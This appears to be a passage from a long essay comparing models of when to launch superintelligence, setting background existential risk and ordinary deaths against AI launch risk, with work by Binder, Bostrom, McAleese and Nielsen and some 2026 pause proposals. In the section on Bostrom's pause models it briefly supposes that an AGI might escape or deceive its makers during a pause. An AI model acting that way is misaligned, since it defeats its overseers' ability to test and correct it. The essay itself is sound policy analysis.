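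Barnett also thinks that a pause lasting more than a few decades would probably require a global police state. The price of computing has halved every two or three years since 1945, so if a ban on chip production made chips ten times as expensive, about a decade of ordinary progress would cancel the increase. Better algorithms also reduce the amount of computing developers need. He cites an uncertain estimate that in computer vision this amount halved every nine months, which would mean a 10,000-fold reduction in ten years. Eventually the police would have to monitor ordinary computers and stop researchers from sharing ideas. If such a regime became permanent, it could itself be an existential catastrophe.

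One reader replied that governments would rather give up the pause than accept totalitarian rule. This seems likely, given how hard it has been to close tax havens, Barnett's own example of failed cooperation. A long pause would then be more likely to collapse than to last forever. Barnett accepts that a police state would be better than a clearly imminent AI catastrophe, but he doubts that AI is that dangerous. He expects companies to train most advanced systems to be more ethical than most people. Someone who shares that view has little to gain from waiting, even if background risk is low.

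### A model of when to launch

Damon Binder published a simple model of this choice in 2021. Let *h* be the yearly background risk and *p*(*t*) the risk of existential catastrophe if people launch a superintelligence after waiting *t* years. The model assumes that a successful launch makes humanity safe for good. The chance that humanity survives is then

survival = e^(−*ht*) × (1 − *p*(*t*)).

The first factor is the chance of getting through the wait, and the second is the chance that the launch goes well.

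Taking the derivative with respect to *t* shows that waiting a little longer improves the chance of survival as long as

−*p*′(*t*) > *h*(1 − *p*(*t*)).

The left side is how fast the launch risk is falling. The right side is the risk added by waiting, which is the background risk multiplied by the chance that a launch would succeed. The chance of success matters because a pandemic that ends humanity before the launch changes the final outcome only if the launch would have succeeded.

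Suppose that safety research reduces the launch risk by a constant proportion *g* each year, so that −*p*′ = *gp*. The two sides are equal when *gp* = *h*(1 − *p*), and the best moment to launch is when

*p* = *h*/(*g* + *h*).

In the table, the launch risk starts at 20% and falls by 5% of its current value each year. Both figures are illustrative. The middle row treats all of Alexander's 50% as existential risk and spreads it evenly over the century. Launching immediately would give an 80% chance of survival in every row.

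| Yearly background risk | Launch risk at the best moment | Best waiting time | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.088% (from Ord) | 1.7% | 49 years | 94.1% |
| 0.69% (from Alexander) | 12% | 10 years | 82.0% |
| 1% | 17% | 4 years | 80.3% |

Even the alarming reading of Alexander's figure justifies a ten-year delay. If the yearly background risk is 1%, waiting four years is hardly better than launching AI immediately, but waiting 49 years would reduce the chance of survival to about 60%. With Ord's lower figure, launching immediately is the serious mistake, because it gives up 14 percentage points in the chance of survival.

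In the model, delay also has an upper limit, however quickly safety improves. Waiting can at best reduce the launch risk to zero, and over a long enough wait, the accumulated background risk exceeds the launch risk removed. If the launch risk starts at 20%, the limit is ln(1.25)/*h*, where *h* is the yearly background risk. That is about 254 years with Ord's figure and 22 years if the yearly risk is 1%. If background risk never falls below some minimum above zero, humanity will eventually perish without superintelligence, so even a dangerous launch is better than a permanent ban. This doesn't hold if a launch is certain to fail, or if people can remove the background risk another way.

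The level of risk at which it is best to launch does not depend on how high the risk is today. In the first row, someone who thinks that a launch today would be 95% likely to kill everyone should still launch when the risk falls to 1.7%, but that would take about 80 years.

Governments may launch earlier than would be best for humanity. A government that sees a 1% yearly chance of its own destruction, for example in a war, would launch at a risk of 17%, even if Ord's figure was right for humanity as a whole. If a new safety technique cut the launch risk from 20% to 15%, the government would launch, although humanity would do better to wait until the risk was below 2%. Binder concludes that publishing a safety technique can raise existential risk. That would happen only if something, such as a treaty, would otherwise have made the government wait for an even lower risk.

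### Which dangers make delay costly

McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, compared the risk from AI with other dangers, using his own guesses for AI and Ord's estimates for the rest. He guessed that launching a superintelligence in 2022 would carry a 50% existential risk, and that alignment research would reduce this by one percentage point a year. He called these numbers very uncertain but thought that getting the order of magnitude right was enough for the comparison.

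He first considered the state risks: nuclear war, climate change, other environmental damage, natural pandemics, and natural disasters such as asteroids. Together they add about 0.003% of existential risk a year, about 300 times less than the percentage point he expected from alignment research. Even a thousand years of exposure would add only about 3%. If these were the only other dangers, there would be almost no existential reason to hurry.

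The case for speed therefore depends mostly on engineered pandemics and on technologies that don't exist yet, which together carry about an 8% risk of existential catastrophe over the century by Ord's estimates. McAleese treats these as transition risks. Like Bostrom in 2003, he saw an argument for developing superintelligence first, so that it could guide people through the others. But this would also leave less time for alignment research, which he thought could cancel the benefit or even increase total risk.

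On these figures, waiting is clearly better at first, because each year of delay cuts AI risk by one percentage point, more than ten times the 0.088% yearly background risk that Ord's estimates imply. With McAleese's steady decline in AI risk, launching while any measurable AI risk remained could be right only if background risk exceeded 1% a year. McAleese expected the returns on alignment research to diminish eventually, so he did not favour delaying AI for centuries.

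Because the main dangers come from new inventions, the risk from delaying AI also depends on which other technologies people slow down. If biologists continue at full speed while AI development is delayed, 0.088% a year may be a fair average for *h*. If governments held back every dangerous technology, *h* might fall towards 0.003%, and the best delay in Binder's model would grow from 49 years to about 116. *h* would remain somewhat above 0.003%, because people can already modify viruses. Still, the trade-off argument is much stronger against slowing AI alone than against slowing all dangerous technology.

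The economists Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024) defend the opposite policy, speeding up technology in general. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, they argue that faster progress can lower the total risk even if it raises the risk in each year, because humanity spends less time at each dangerous level of technology. As an invented example, suppose humanity must pass through a stage with a risk of 0.2% a year. If the stage lasts 100 years, the total risk is 18%. If progress is twice as fast, the stage lasts 50 years and the total risk is 9.5%.

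Their other reason, from Aschenbrenner's earlier model, is that richer societies will spend more on safety, so growth would make the safer period arrive sooner. In the December 2025 version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner add that stagnation is not safe if any risky technology already exists, and that the growth rate with the lowest total risk "may easily be high".

The result is about accelerating all technology together, so it doesn't show that people should hurry to build superintelligence. In the 2024 version, acceleration can raise risk if policy fails badly enough or if the speed itself is dangerous, as it may well be when people rush to launch a superintelligence. *Book Review*, a critique of the growth argument, objects that the argument is mostly true for risks that persist over time and less true for transition risks. For example, if a launch carries a 20% risk whenever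 it happens, doing everything twice as fast leaves that risk unchanged, and halving the preparation time could increase it.

The risk from slowing AI also depends on how large the existing dangers are. At 0.003% a year, 300 years of stagnation would add less than one percentage point of existential risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner are right that stagnation would eventually be fatal at any constant risk, but McAleese's figures give little reason for haste in the coming decades. *Existential risk and growth deep dive 2*, a commentary on the paper presenting Aschenbrenner's earlier version of the model, also concludes that the paper shouldn't change people's views much. It finds some common objections weak and others strong.

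### Whether superintelligence would end background risk

Binder's model assumes background risk falls to zero after a successful launch. If some background risk remains, *h* in the formula should be the yearly background risk before launch minus the yearly background risk afterwards. If superintelligence halves Ord's yearly figure of 0.088%, the best wait rises from 49 years to about 63. If superintelligence increases the risk from pandemics and war, background risk gives no reason to launch.

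Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that superintelligence could increase this risk even if developers solve alignment. An AI that understands nature well enough to cure diseases would also understand how to cause them. It could quickly uncover "recipes for ruin" that people might otherwise take centuries to find. A cult such as Aum Shinrikyo, which recruited scientists and tried to bring about the apocalypse, would no longer need its own expertise in biology.

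Developers can train an AI to refuse such requests, but Nielsen doubts that this protection will last, because armed forces will want systems that don't refuse them and some groups will release models that anyone can alter. He reports that the biologist Kevin Esvelt needed only a few hundred dollars to retrain a freely available model to give much more help with dangerous pathogens. Once several groups have superintelligence, one well-behaved system cannot keep the others from helping an attacker. Nielsen makes the same objection to raising human intelligence, since he thinks the danger comes from greater understanding, whether a brain or a computer has it.

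Nielsen thinks the best reply is that institutions will adapt as they have before, with superintelligence to help them. Governments could control the machines that make DNA, screen orders for dangerous sequences and watch suspicious groups. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* likewise predicts that very rapid AI progress will bring better tools for coordination and government, as well as new bioweapons and drone swarms. Nielsen accepts that people overcome most problems by adapting their institutions, but fears that superintelligence would leave too little time to adapt. He also points out that a simple weapon can be very hard to defend against.

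Superintelligence could end background risk more reliably if it could stop people from using dangerous technology. McAleese suggests something similar when he says that the first aligned system might prevent anyone from building a misaligned one. But a system able to do that everywhere would need surveillance and force comparable to those of the police state that Barnett fears from a long pause. People who reject a permanent ban on AI because enforcing it would be tyrannical therefore need to explain how superintelligence would protect everyone without similar control.

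One possible answer is to give AI control only over the most dangerous actions. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Alexander describes a proposal in which trusted AI systems hold the final say over nuclear missiles while elected leaders and other rulers keep control of ordinary policy. If someone ordered a nuclear attack for no reason, the AI would refuse. This might make nuclear war much less likely, but nuclear war is a small part of Ord's total. Preventing an engineered pandemic is harder, because the attacker may be a few people in an ordinary laboratory.

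### What AI does to background risk before superintelligence

AI could affect pandemics and war long before anyone builds a superintelligence. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts and 22 superforecasters about epidemics that people cause by accident or on purpose. The median expert put the yearly chance of such an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if an AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving. Most of the experts had not expected an AI to do this before 2030, but further testing showed that one already had.

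If the fivefold increase applied equally to Ord's estimate for engineered pandemics, total background risk in Binder's model would rise from 0.088% to about 0.22% a year, and the best wait would fall from 49 years to 31. But an epidemic that kills 100,000 people is far from extinction, so existential risk could rise by much more or less than fivefold. Screening DNA orders and putting stronger safeguards on AI models don't require superintelligence, and the experts thought these measures would bring the yearly chance of such an epidemic back down to about 0.4%.

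Practical tests have been less alarming than the forecasts. In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site ran a trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. For up to eight weeks, they attempted tasks similar to the steps needed to produce a virus. One group could use AI models, and the other had only the internet. About 5% of the AI group completed the core steps, compared with 7% of the internet-only group, a difference that could be due to chance. The AI group did slightly better on most individual tasks. The result suggests that the AI models of mid-2025 did not make novices dangerous, but it shows little about skilled attackers or the stronger models of 2026.

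AI might also make war more likely. In an interview summarised in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo listed a third world war among the main dangers of building superintelligence. One country's lead in AI could threaten the balance of power. In Alexander's example, the American and Chinese economies start out equal, but America's grows by 150% a year and China's by 100%, so after ten years America's is about nine times as large. A country that expected to fall this far behind might prefer to fight early.

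These dangers can strengthen or weaken the trade-off argument. If attackers can already use less advanced AI, it is riskier to wait for a superintelligence that could protect people. But if the dangerous abilities are still to come, slowing AI delays them too. The argument is therefore strongest if AI progress stops at a level where systems can help attackers but not yet defenders.

AI short of superintelligence can also help defenders. AlphaFold, a program from Google DeepMind, predicts the shapes of proteins, which helps biologists design drugs and vaccines. AI can also search waste-water samples for unfamiliar pathogens, and other defences, such as clean indoor air, hardly need AI. Improvements that people can make without superintelligence weaken the case for hurrying towards it, because they leave it less risk to remove. If these measures halved background risk, the best wait in the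 model would again be about 63 years.

### Whether waiting makes AI safer

Delay is useful only if people use the time to make AI safer. If the launch risk starts at 20% and background risk is 0.088% a year, waiting initially lowers total risk as long as safety research reduces the launch risk by more than about 0.35% of its value each year. If background risk is 1% a year, research must reduce the launch risk by more than 4% of its value each year. Someone who accepts Ord's figures can therefore be quite pessimistic about alignment research and still favour a delay.

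However, a long wait is less rewarding if research is slow. If the launch risk falls by 1% of its value each year instead of 5%, the best wait using Ord's figure grows from 49 years to about 91, but the chance of survival at the end drops from 94% to 85%.

Opponents of a pause argue that it would also slow alignment research, which needs advanced systems to experiment on. In 2023, Alexander considered this one of the main uncertainties, though the few alignment researchers he had asked told him that GPT-4, then one of the most capable models, still gave them plenty to do. He thought the best time to pause might be just before AI became dangerous, when researchers would have the most useful systems to study. But perhaps nobody would recognise that moment when it came.

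A pause could also make the eventual launch more dangerous. McAleese worries that cheaper and better chips would let many more groups build superintelligence, including small ones that could not afford a safety team. More competitors would find it harder to agree and would have more reason to race. To avoid this, governments would have to slow chip production as well as AI training.

Nielsen warns that alignment research can speed AI up. Training with human feedback, in which people rate an AI's answers, made ChatGPT polite enough to become a popular product. Its success drew huge sums into the race to build more powerful systems. In Binder's model, such research lowers the risk *p* but also brings the launch closer. Lowering the risk from 20% to 18% does not help if it leads someone to launch ten years earlier and those ten years of work would have lowered the risk to 12%.

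### The slowdowns proposed in 2026

In 2026, AI developers and forecasters proposed much shorter delays than the model's recommended delay with Ord's figures. In September, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for companies and governments to coordinate the pace of AI progress. He hoped this would gain an extra year or two.

*AI 2040*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, describes how the United States and China could delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The AI Futures Project is a non-profit research group led by Kokotajlo, and it offers the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. Axios' *First look* quotes Thomas Larsen, one of the scenario's six authors, who hopes to spread the last stage of development over perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

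According to Alexander's summary, the two governments would register nearly all advanced chips, move them into data centres that both sides could inspect, and raise the permitted level of AI together. In the mid-2030s they would pause for several years at systems about as capable as the best human experts. These AIs would work on alignment inside guarded data centres, and would also cure diseases and advise voters. The economy would still roughly double every year, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Humanity would therefore have a great deal of new intelligence to use against background risk during the pause.

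The next table gives the chance of survival for delays of different lengths, again with a launch risk that starts at 20% and falls by 5% of its value each year.

| Yearly background risk | No delay | 2 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.088% | 80.0% | 81.8% | 87.1% | 92.2% |
| 0.69% | 80.0% | 80.8% | 82.0% | 79.3% |
| 1% | 80.0% | 80.3% | 79.5% | 73.4% |

A two-year delay is worthwhile in every row, and would remain so unless background risk exceeded about 1.2% a year. The threshold for a ten-year delay is 0.94%, about ten times Ord's figure, and for a 25-year delay it is about 0.66%. Even if powerful AI tripled Ord's background risk throughout a ten-year delay, the chance of survival would be 85.6%, well above 80%. On these assumptions, background risk is a weak objection to either of the 2026 proposals.

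A more serious danger is that the agreement might fail. Suppose there is a one in four chance that the treaty collapses at the end of the ten years and leads to a rushed launch with a 40% risk of catastrophe. The chance of survival with Ord's background risk then falls from 87.1% to 80.2%, almost the same as with no delay. The real chance of collapse may be higher than one in four, given the history of arms control. Alexander points out that the nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years, and that the treaties limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons held for a few decades but ended in 2026.

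Cheating is another problem. The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips, and that a side using the hidden 1.5% to build military AI would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Better algorithms could shorten that time. In an online discussion of *AI 2040*, one critic argued that researchers might discover a method efficient enough to run a superintelligence on modest hardware, and wanted governments to restrict the publication of new ideas. Kokotajlo was open to this but worried that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge how dangerous AI was.

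Alexander adds background risk to these reasons for not waiting too long. He writes that as a delay goes on, the risk from AI falls and the other risks rise "until eventually they meet in the middle", which he expects to take decades, not centuries. In Binder's model, however, the best time to stop waiting depends on how fast the risks change, so it is not quite the point where they are equal. With Ord's figures, the best wait ends when the launch risk is 1.7%, although the background risk accumulated by then is about 4%.

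He thinks background risk would allow a slightly longer delay than would the dangers of treaty collapse, hidden chips or better algorithms. Some participants in the discussion wanted a version of the plan that would gain more than 25 years, and one author agreed that it might even be better than the ten-year delay. With Ord's figures, the model supports the longer delay if the treaty could last that long.

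## What slowing AI costs people alive today

About 170,000 people die of old age, disease and accidents every day, or 62 million a year. If a well-aligned superintelligence could cure disease and stop ageing, delaying it by ten years might lead to some 600 million preventable deaths. This harm is separate from the existential risk of slowing AI, though people often confuse the two. The deaths would not threaten humanity's survival, because other people would keep having children.

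How heavily the costs of slowing AI to people alive today weigh against the risk of extinction depends on whose interests count. On a *person-affecting view*, only the interests of people who already exist count, while an *impersonal view* also includes everyone who might come to exist. A decision today that would painlessly end humanity in 150 years might be the worst in history on an impersonal view, but it would hardly matter on a strict person-affecting view, because everyone now alive would be dead by then.

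In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom works out what the person-affecting view implies. He compares building superintelligence to surgery for severe heart disease rather than to Russian roulette. The patient may die during the operation but will certainly die without it.

### Launching now or never

Bostrom's simplest model allows only two choices, launching a superintelligence immediately or never launching one. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left to live. With it, he supposes medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. People would then live another 1,400 years on average.

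If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which means when *x* is below 97%. The general condition is

*x* < 1 − (*q*₀ *m*₁)/(*q*₁ *m*₀).

Here *m*₀ is the yearly risk of death without superintelligence, and *m*₁ is the yearly risk after a successful launch. The quality of a year of life is *q*₀ before the launch and *q*₁ after it. If quality stays the same, with *m*₀ = 1/40 and *m*₁ = 1/1,400, the threshold is 97.1%. If life is twice as good after the launch, the threshold rises to 98.6%.

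The threshold depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, *m*₁ would be 1/60 and the threshold would fall to 33%. The model also assumes that failure kills everyone. A misaligned superintelligence might not do that, or it might do something worse, such as permanently enslaving people, which the model leaves out.

### How long to wait

The choice between now and never leaves out what most people who want to slow AI propose, which is to build it later and more safely. Bostrom's next model therefore lets the risk of a launch fall by a fixed proportion each year. The best moment to launch is when the risk has fallen to

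*p* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*),

where *r* is the continuous rate at which safety work reduces the risk. If the risk is already below this level, people gain by launching at once.

The table gives Bostrom's best waiting times for a launch risk that starts at 50%. Each column after the first adds an assumption to the one before it.

| Yearly fall in launch risk | Basic model | Future years discounted by 3% a year | Life after launch twice as good | Extra years worth less and less |
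|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | none | 142 years | none | 1.9 years |
| 1% | none | 29 years | none | 4.4 years |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.2 years | 3.6 years |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.7 years | 1.5 years | 1.6 years |

In the basic model, both very slow and very fast safety progress favour an early launch. Each year of waiting carries a 2.5% chance of dying first. Someone who dies waiting loses a long life only if the launch would have succeeded, so at a launch risk of 50%, a year's wait lowers a person's chance of a long life by about 1.2 percentage points. If safety work cuts the launch risk by 1% of its current value each year, the first year removes only half a point, and waiting isn't worthwhile. If it cuts the risk by 10% a year, the first year removes five points, and waiting is worthwhile for several years. If it cuts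 the risk by 90% a year, the risk falls to about 1% after 1.7 years, and waiting longer would gain little.

*Discounting* means giving less weight to benefits the later they come. At 3% a year, a year of life ten years from now counts about three-quarters as much as one today. Forty expected years are then worth about 18 undiscounted ones, and 1,400 are worth only about 33. This lowers the threshold in the first model from 97% to 44%, so someone who discounts at this rate has much less reason to gamble.

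But discounting can also be a reason to launch early. If life after a successful launch would be much better, and not only longer, an impatient person wants it to begin soon. The table shows some of this effect. With a 1% yearly fall in risk, doubling the quality of later life cuts the best wait from 29 years to zero.

Bostrom also allows for each extra year being worth less than the one before. Few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately. He uses the function *u*(*x*) = *x*^(1−γ)/(1−γ), where *x* is the total discounted, quality-adjusted years of life and γ measures aversion to risk. He takes γ = 0.26 from studies of how people value length of life. Doubling *x* then multiplies its value by only 1.67, so a person would refuse the coin toss. Including risk aversion makes the best waits somewhat longer, but still favors launching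 at a high risk in some cases. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best time to launch is when the chance of killing everyone is about 21%.

### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Researchers may learn much faster how to make an AGI safe once they have one to examine. Bostrom therefore divides the wait into the years before anyone can build an AGI and a deliberate pause between building it and releasing it widely. In one of his scenarios, risk falls at an annual rate of 70% for the first 0.3 years of the pause, 25% for the next year, 5% for the five years after that, and 2% from then on.

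The first 1.3 years of this pause cut the risk from 50% to 26%, while the next five years cut it by only about six more percentage points. The best pause in the scenario lasts 1.3 years for starting risks of 20% and 50%, and 6.3 years for starting risks of 80% or more.

His practical summary is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly until AGI is possible and then being ready to slow down before releasing it. Suppose AGI is ten years away, the risk starts at 50%, and research before AGI would reduce it by 5% a year. If people could have AGI today instead, the best plan in the model is to build it now, pause for 1.3 years, and launch at a risk of 26%. Waiting the ten years and then pausing for 1.3 years would have lowered the risk to about 16%, so the best plan accepts about ten percentage points more risk to launch ten years sooner.

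This advice depends on the assumed burst of progress, which comes from Bostrom's judgement, not from data. The model also assumes that an AGI is harmless until its launch. If the AGI could escape or deceive its makers during the pause, the pause itself would be dangerous.

In another version, researchers don't know the risk but can test for it, and a dangerous system is more likely to fail each test. The best policy is to launch sooner if the system keeps passing and later if it fails, instead of fixing a date in advance. This helps only if the people in charge are willing to stop after a failed test.

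Bostrom finds a pause most attractive when the leading developer uses up its lead over competitors to take extra precautions. Such a pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up. A government moratorium could last longer, but if it exempted national security, AI work might move from civilian companies to the armed forces. Pausing too early might also make people less willing to pause later, when a pause would do more good.

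### Ordinary deaths drive the result

The 2.5% yearly risk of death in Bostrom's model is about 28 times the 0.088% background risk implied by Ord's estimates, so background risk barely affects the best time to launch. If the launch risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, adding all of Ord's background risk to ordinary mortality shortens the best wait from 9.4 years to 9.1. A reader who thinks pandemics and nuclear war will never end humanity could still accept nearly every number in the paper.

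If we count only background risk, as Binder's model of humanity's survival does, the best wait is 39 years, given the same starting risk and rate of safety progress. The launch risk by then is 0.8%, and humanity's chance of survival is about 96%. Launching after 9.4 years, which is best for the life expectancy of existing people, lowers that chance to about 81%, adding about 15 percentage points of existential risk.

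This resembles the conflict Binder noticed between humanity and governments that think only of their own survival. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, he was surprised at how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble, even for humanity.

The paper therefore does not support conclusion B, that slowing AI adds to existential risk. Bostrom mentions that superintelligence might reduce background risk, but his models mainly measure how many years existing people can expect to live. He had also planned to analyse which timing would minimise existential risk, but left this for future work that he warned "might never get done".

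Even for existing people, the constant 2.5% death rate exaggerates the harm of a short wait. At that rate, about 200 million of the world's eight billion people would die each year, but the actual number is 62 million, or about 0.8%. Most people now alive will die decades from now, when they are old. Putting 0.8% into the formula raises the best wait from 9.4 years to about 20. The right figure lies somewhere between the two, because today's population will age during the wait and its death rate will rise.

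The best time to launch also depends on a person's age. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has a risk of death as low as Bostrom expects after a successful launch, so launching this year would not make her any safer from ordinary causes. In the model, someone with a constant 10% chance of dying each year is better off launching than waiting once the risk from launching is below about 48%, if safety work reduces that risk by 10% a year. Bostrom adds that giving priority to the worst off would usually favour an earlier launch, because the old, sick and poor have less to lose. The view that life beyond about 70 adds little value would favour waiting, but he rejects it because old age would no longer bring illness and decline after a successful launch.

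### Whether the person-affecting view is the right one

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström accuses Bostrom of a "motte-and-bailey", in which someone makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. Here the bold claim is that humanity should hurry, and the modest one is that Bostrom has only calculated what a particular moral view implies. Häggström thinks Bostrom is responsible for choosing to publish this analysis first and leaving the impersonal one until later.

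When a reader made much the same complaint, Bostrom answered that he would not argue for the person-affecting view as correct or endorse it all things considered. He thinks it is worth studying separately because it may be part of a more complicated and plausible view. He also admitted that people might well quote the paper in the misleading way the reader feared. His defence is reasonable for moral philosophy, but "swift to harbor" is practical advice that rests on the part of the analysis he finished.

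Häggström also objects that the paper doesn't discuss consent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds a superintelligence. Replying to a related criticism, Bostrom said that one can study the trade-offs to inform a choice without settling who should make it. But his comparison with surgery is weakest on this point, because a heart patient who agrees to an operation risks only their own life, while whoever launches a superintelligence risks everybody's.

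Another difficulty is that existing people care about more than the length and quality of their own lives. Many want their children to have happy lives and humanity to continue. Bostrom replied that concern for one's children favours waiting, while concern for one's ageing parents favours hurrying. He said the wish that the world not end belonged to the analysis he had set aside. But living people have this wish, so a person-affecting view that counts preferences as well as lifespan could include it.

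Even a modest concern for future generations can justify a much longer wait. Suppose the launch risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year. People who care only about their own lifespan should launch after about nine years, at a risk of 32%, and can expect to live 774 years. If they were willing to give up a tenth of those expected years for future generations, they could wait about 22 years and launch at a risk of 16%.

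One critic pointed out that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have risked humanity's existence for any slim chance of immortality. Bostrom answered that governments already spend far more on their present citizens than on people who might live thousands of years from now. But people can care less about distant generations and still care whether humanity goes extinct.

Another critic compared a 97% chance that everyone dies with a plan that certainly kills 97% of people and gives the rest very long lives. The simple model treats them as equally good. Almost everyone would find the plan monstrous, even though it leaves survivors who could have descendants. Bostrom replied that 97% is only the threshold for raising life expectancy, not a limit on acceptable risk, and that killing people may be morally different from letting a technology advance.

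*Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* objects to the extraordinary moral weight that many effective altruists give to extinction, and to exempting AI from the tools people use to judge other policies. Someone who agrees may consider 62 million deaths a year a strong reason to develop AI faster, but that reason concerns the people who die, not humanity's long-term prospects.

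### Longer lives without superintelligence

In the simple model, existing people have 40 more years to live unless somebody builds a superintelligence. Medicine might extend that, and Bostrom accepts that a breakthrough against ageing could justify a much longer delay. He says it might make sense to wait 50 years if people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, because their risk of dying during the wait would be only about what they now face in less than ten years.

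He also tests a case even more favourable to pausing, in which ordinary mortality drops to its post-launch level as soon as AGI is possible. With a starting risk of 50% and the burst of safety progress described above, the best pause grows from 1.3 years to 6.3. If people discount the future by 1.5% a year instead of 3%, it is 14.9 years.

But he never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, a serious gap in a paper that varies the rate of safety progress in detail. When readers raised this, he answered that longevity medicine has progressed slowly so far and that expensive treatments might not reach most of the world. He hoped that AI short of superintelligence could speed up longevity research, and took this as another reason to pause late rather than early.

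Yudkowsky and Soares go further, arguing that the sick and dying are more likely to survive if nobody builds a superintelligence soon. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, they call "now or never" a false choice. They would like to see superintelligence eventually, but think that rushing to build it would kill the people it is supposed to save. Meanwhile, they suggest, doctors could develop gene therapies and cancer vaccines with help from narrow AI, and people who died too soon could have their brains preserved until medicine could revive them.

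Brain preservation could lower the highest acceptable risk in Bostrom's first model. If it gave everyone a 10% chance of revival into a life of 1,400 years, and a failed AI launch would destroy the preserved brains, that limit would fall from 97% to 87%. Nobody has revived a preserved human brain, so the 10% is only an illustration. Bostrom thinks current methods may already preserve enough for revival, but he notes that hardly anyone signs up for them.

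Most of the disagreement is about how likely people are to die if superintelligence is launched. Yudkowsky and Soares think death is almost certain if it is built soon. Bostrom's simple model also favours never launching if the risk is 99% and there is no safety progress. If the risk is 20%, ordinary medicine and brain preservation would have to succeed very often to give a dying person better odds. Treatments that are decades away offer little hope to someone with a year to live.

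## Enhancing people before building superintelligence

The enhancement-first strategy is to halt progress towards superintelligence, raise human intelligence, and let the enhanced people solve alignment before anyone resumes. Like people who want AI quickly, its supporters think humanity needs more intelligence than it has, but they don't want AI to be the first source of it. They can accept that failing to enhance intelligence is an existential risk without believing that slowing AI creates one.

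### What Yudkowsky and Soares propose

Yudkowsky and Soares make the case for enhancing people first on If Anyone Builds It, the website of their 2025 book. They think alignment is solvable in principle but far beyond today's researchers, many of whom hope to hand the problem to AI. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI able to solve it would already be clever enough to be dangerous, and that nobody could check whether its answer was safe. They would rather hand the problem to people with enhanced intelligence, who would have much the same emotions and basic motives as everyone else.

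Their example is Einstein, who worked out general relativity mostly by thinking, long before satellites carried clocks that showed its effects. People somewhat smarter than him might solve alignment the same way, without experiments that could kill everyone. But Einstein published a mistaken version of the theory in 1913 and took two more years to correct it. The mistake was not dangerous because nobody was about to risk the world on his equations. Enhanced researchers would also need to be able to make mistakes and correct them before anyone relied on their work, which they could not do while companies were racing to launch superintelligence.

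Yudkowsky and Soares therefore insist the halt must come first. They doubt that even people well past Einstein's level could align a superintelligence in six years under the pressure of an arms race, and think such people would need "years or decades". They ask people who dislike enhancement to support the halt anyway and argue later about whether to subsidise enhancement or outlaw it. They favour enhancement among several possible uses of the time a halt would provide, but are very uncertain whether it would work.

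Enhanced people could also help without solving alignment. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, a page from If Anyone Builds It, suggests that they would be better at designing treaties, professional rules and government policies. The page also invites investors, biologists and regulators to get in touch.

A small group that decided what kind of superintelligence to build would hold extraordinary power, and Yudkowsky and Soares accept that people may reasonably fear a power grab. They would choose visibly altruistic people, enhance them slowly, and have them work in a carefully designed institution. By the time an enhanced person is 20, others will have observed their behavior for years. That record offers some protection, though Klaus Fuchs's colleagues on the Manhattan Project trusted him while he was spying for Moscow.

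If nobody today could verify an alignment proposal from an AI, it may also be hard to verify one from enhanced researchers who are cleverer than any living expert. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that humans can usually understand each other's reasoning. Thousands of physicists can follow general relativity, though hardly any of them could have discovered it.

They describe modest enhancement as not particularly drastic. It may be modest compared with a superintelligence, but nobody has ever made a person more able than Einstein, and today's embryo screening offers only a few IQ points.

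### Money and arguments in 2026

In a March 2026 forum post, TsviBT (Benson-Tilsen) asked for more funding for *reprogenetics*, technology that lets parents make genetic choices for their future children. He is not a trained biologist, so he offered to pay an expert, chosen by a sceptical reader, to evaluate his technical arguments.

One reader, Tyler Kolota, said that a charity working to eliminate lead exposure could raise IQ for less than a dollar a point, and doubted that any other method would be cheaper. Benson-Tilsen agreed that lead removal should be a high priority if the figure was right, but noted that lead can only be removed once. He also wanted more people of exceptional ability, because he thinks humanity is short of ideas. Kolota suspected that there is a greater shortage of people who can carry out existing ideas. Kolota's view seems closer to the truth for pandemics, where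 many good defences exist but governments have not used them, while Benson-Tilsen's seems closer for alignment.

Another reader, Riccardo Zucco, proposed aligning an AI first and then using it to develop enhancement faster and more safely. That order is better if today's researchers can align a superintelligence. Benson-Tilsen thinks they are nowhere near doing so, and that more money for alignment research would hardly help at the moment.

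The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which organises grants for charities and companies, opened a grant round in 2026 called Human Self-Enhancement and Empowerment (HSEE). The money comes from Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped create Skype. The fund estimates that the round will distribute $2 million to $4 million, about a tenth of what it expects to give this year. HSEE covers technical research on enhancement and philosophical research on how people should use it. Applications closed on 8 July, and the fund expects to announce its recommendations by the end of November.

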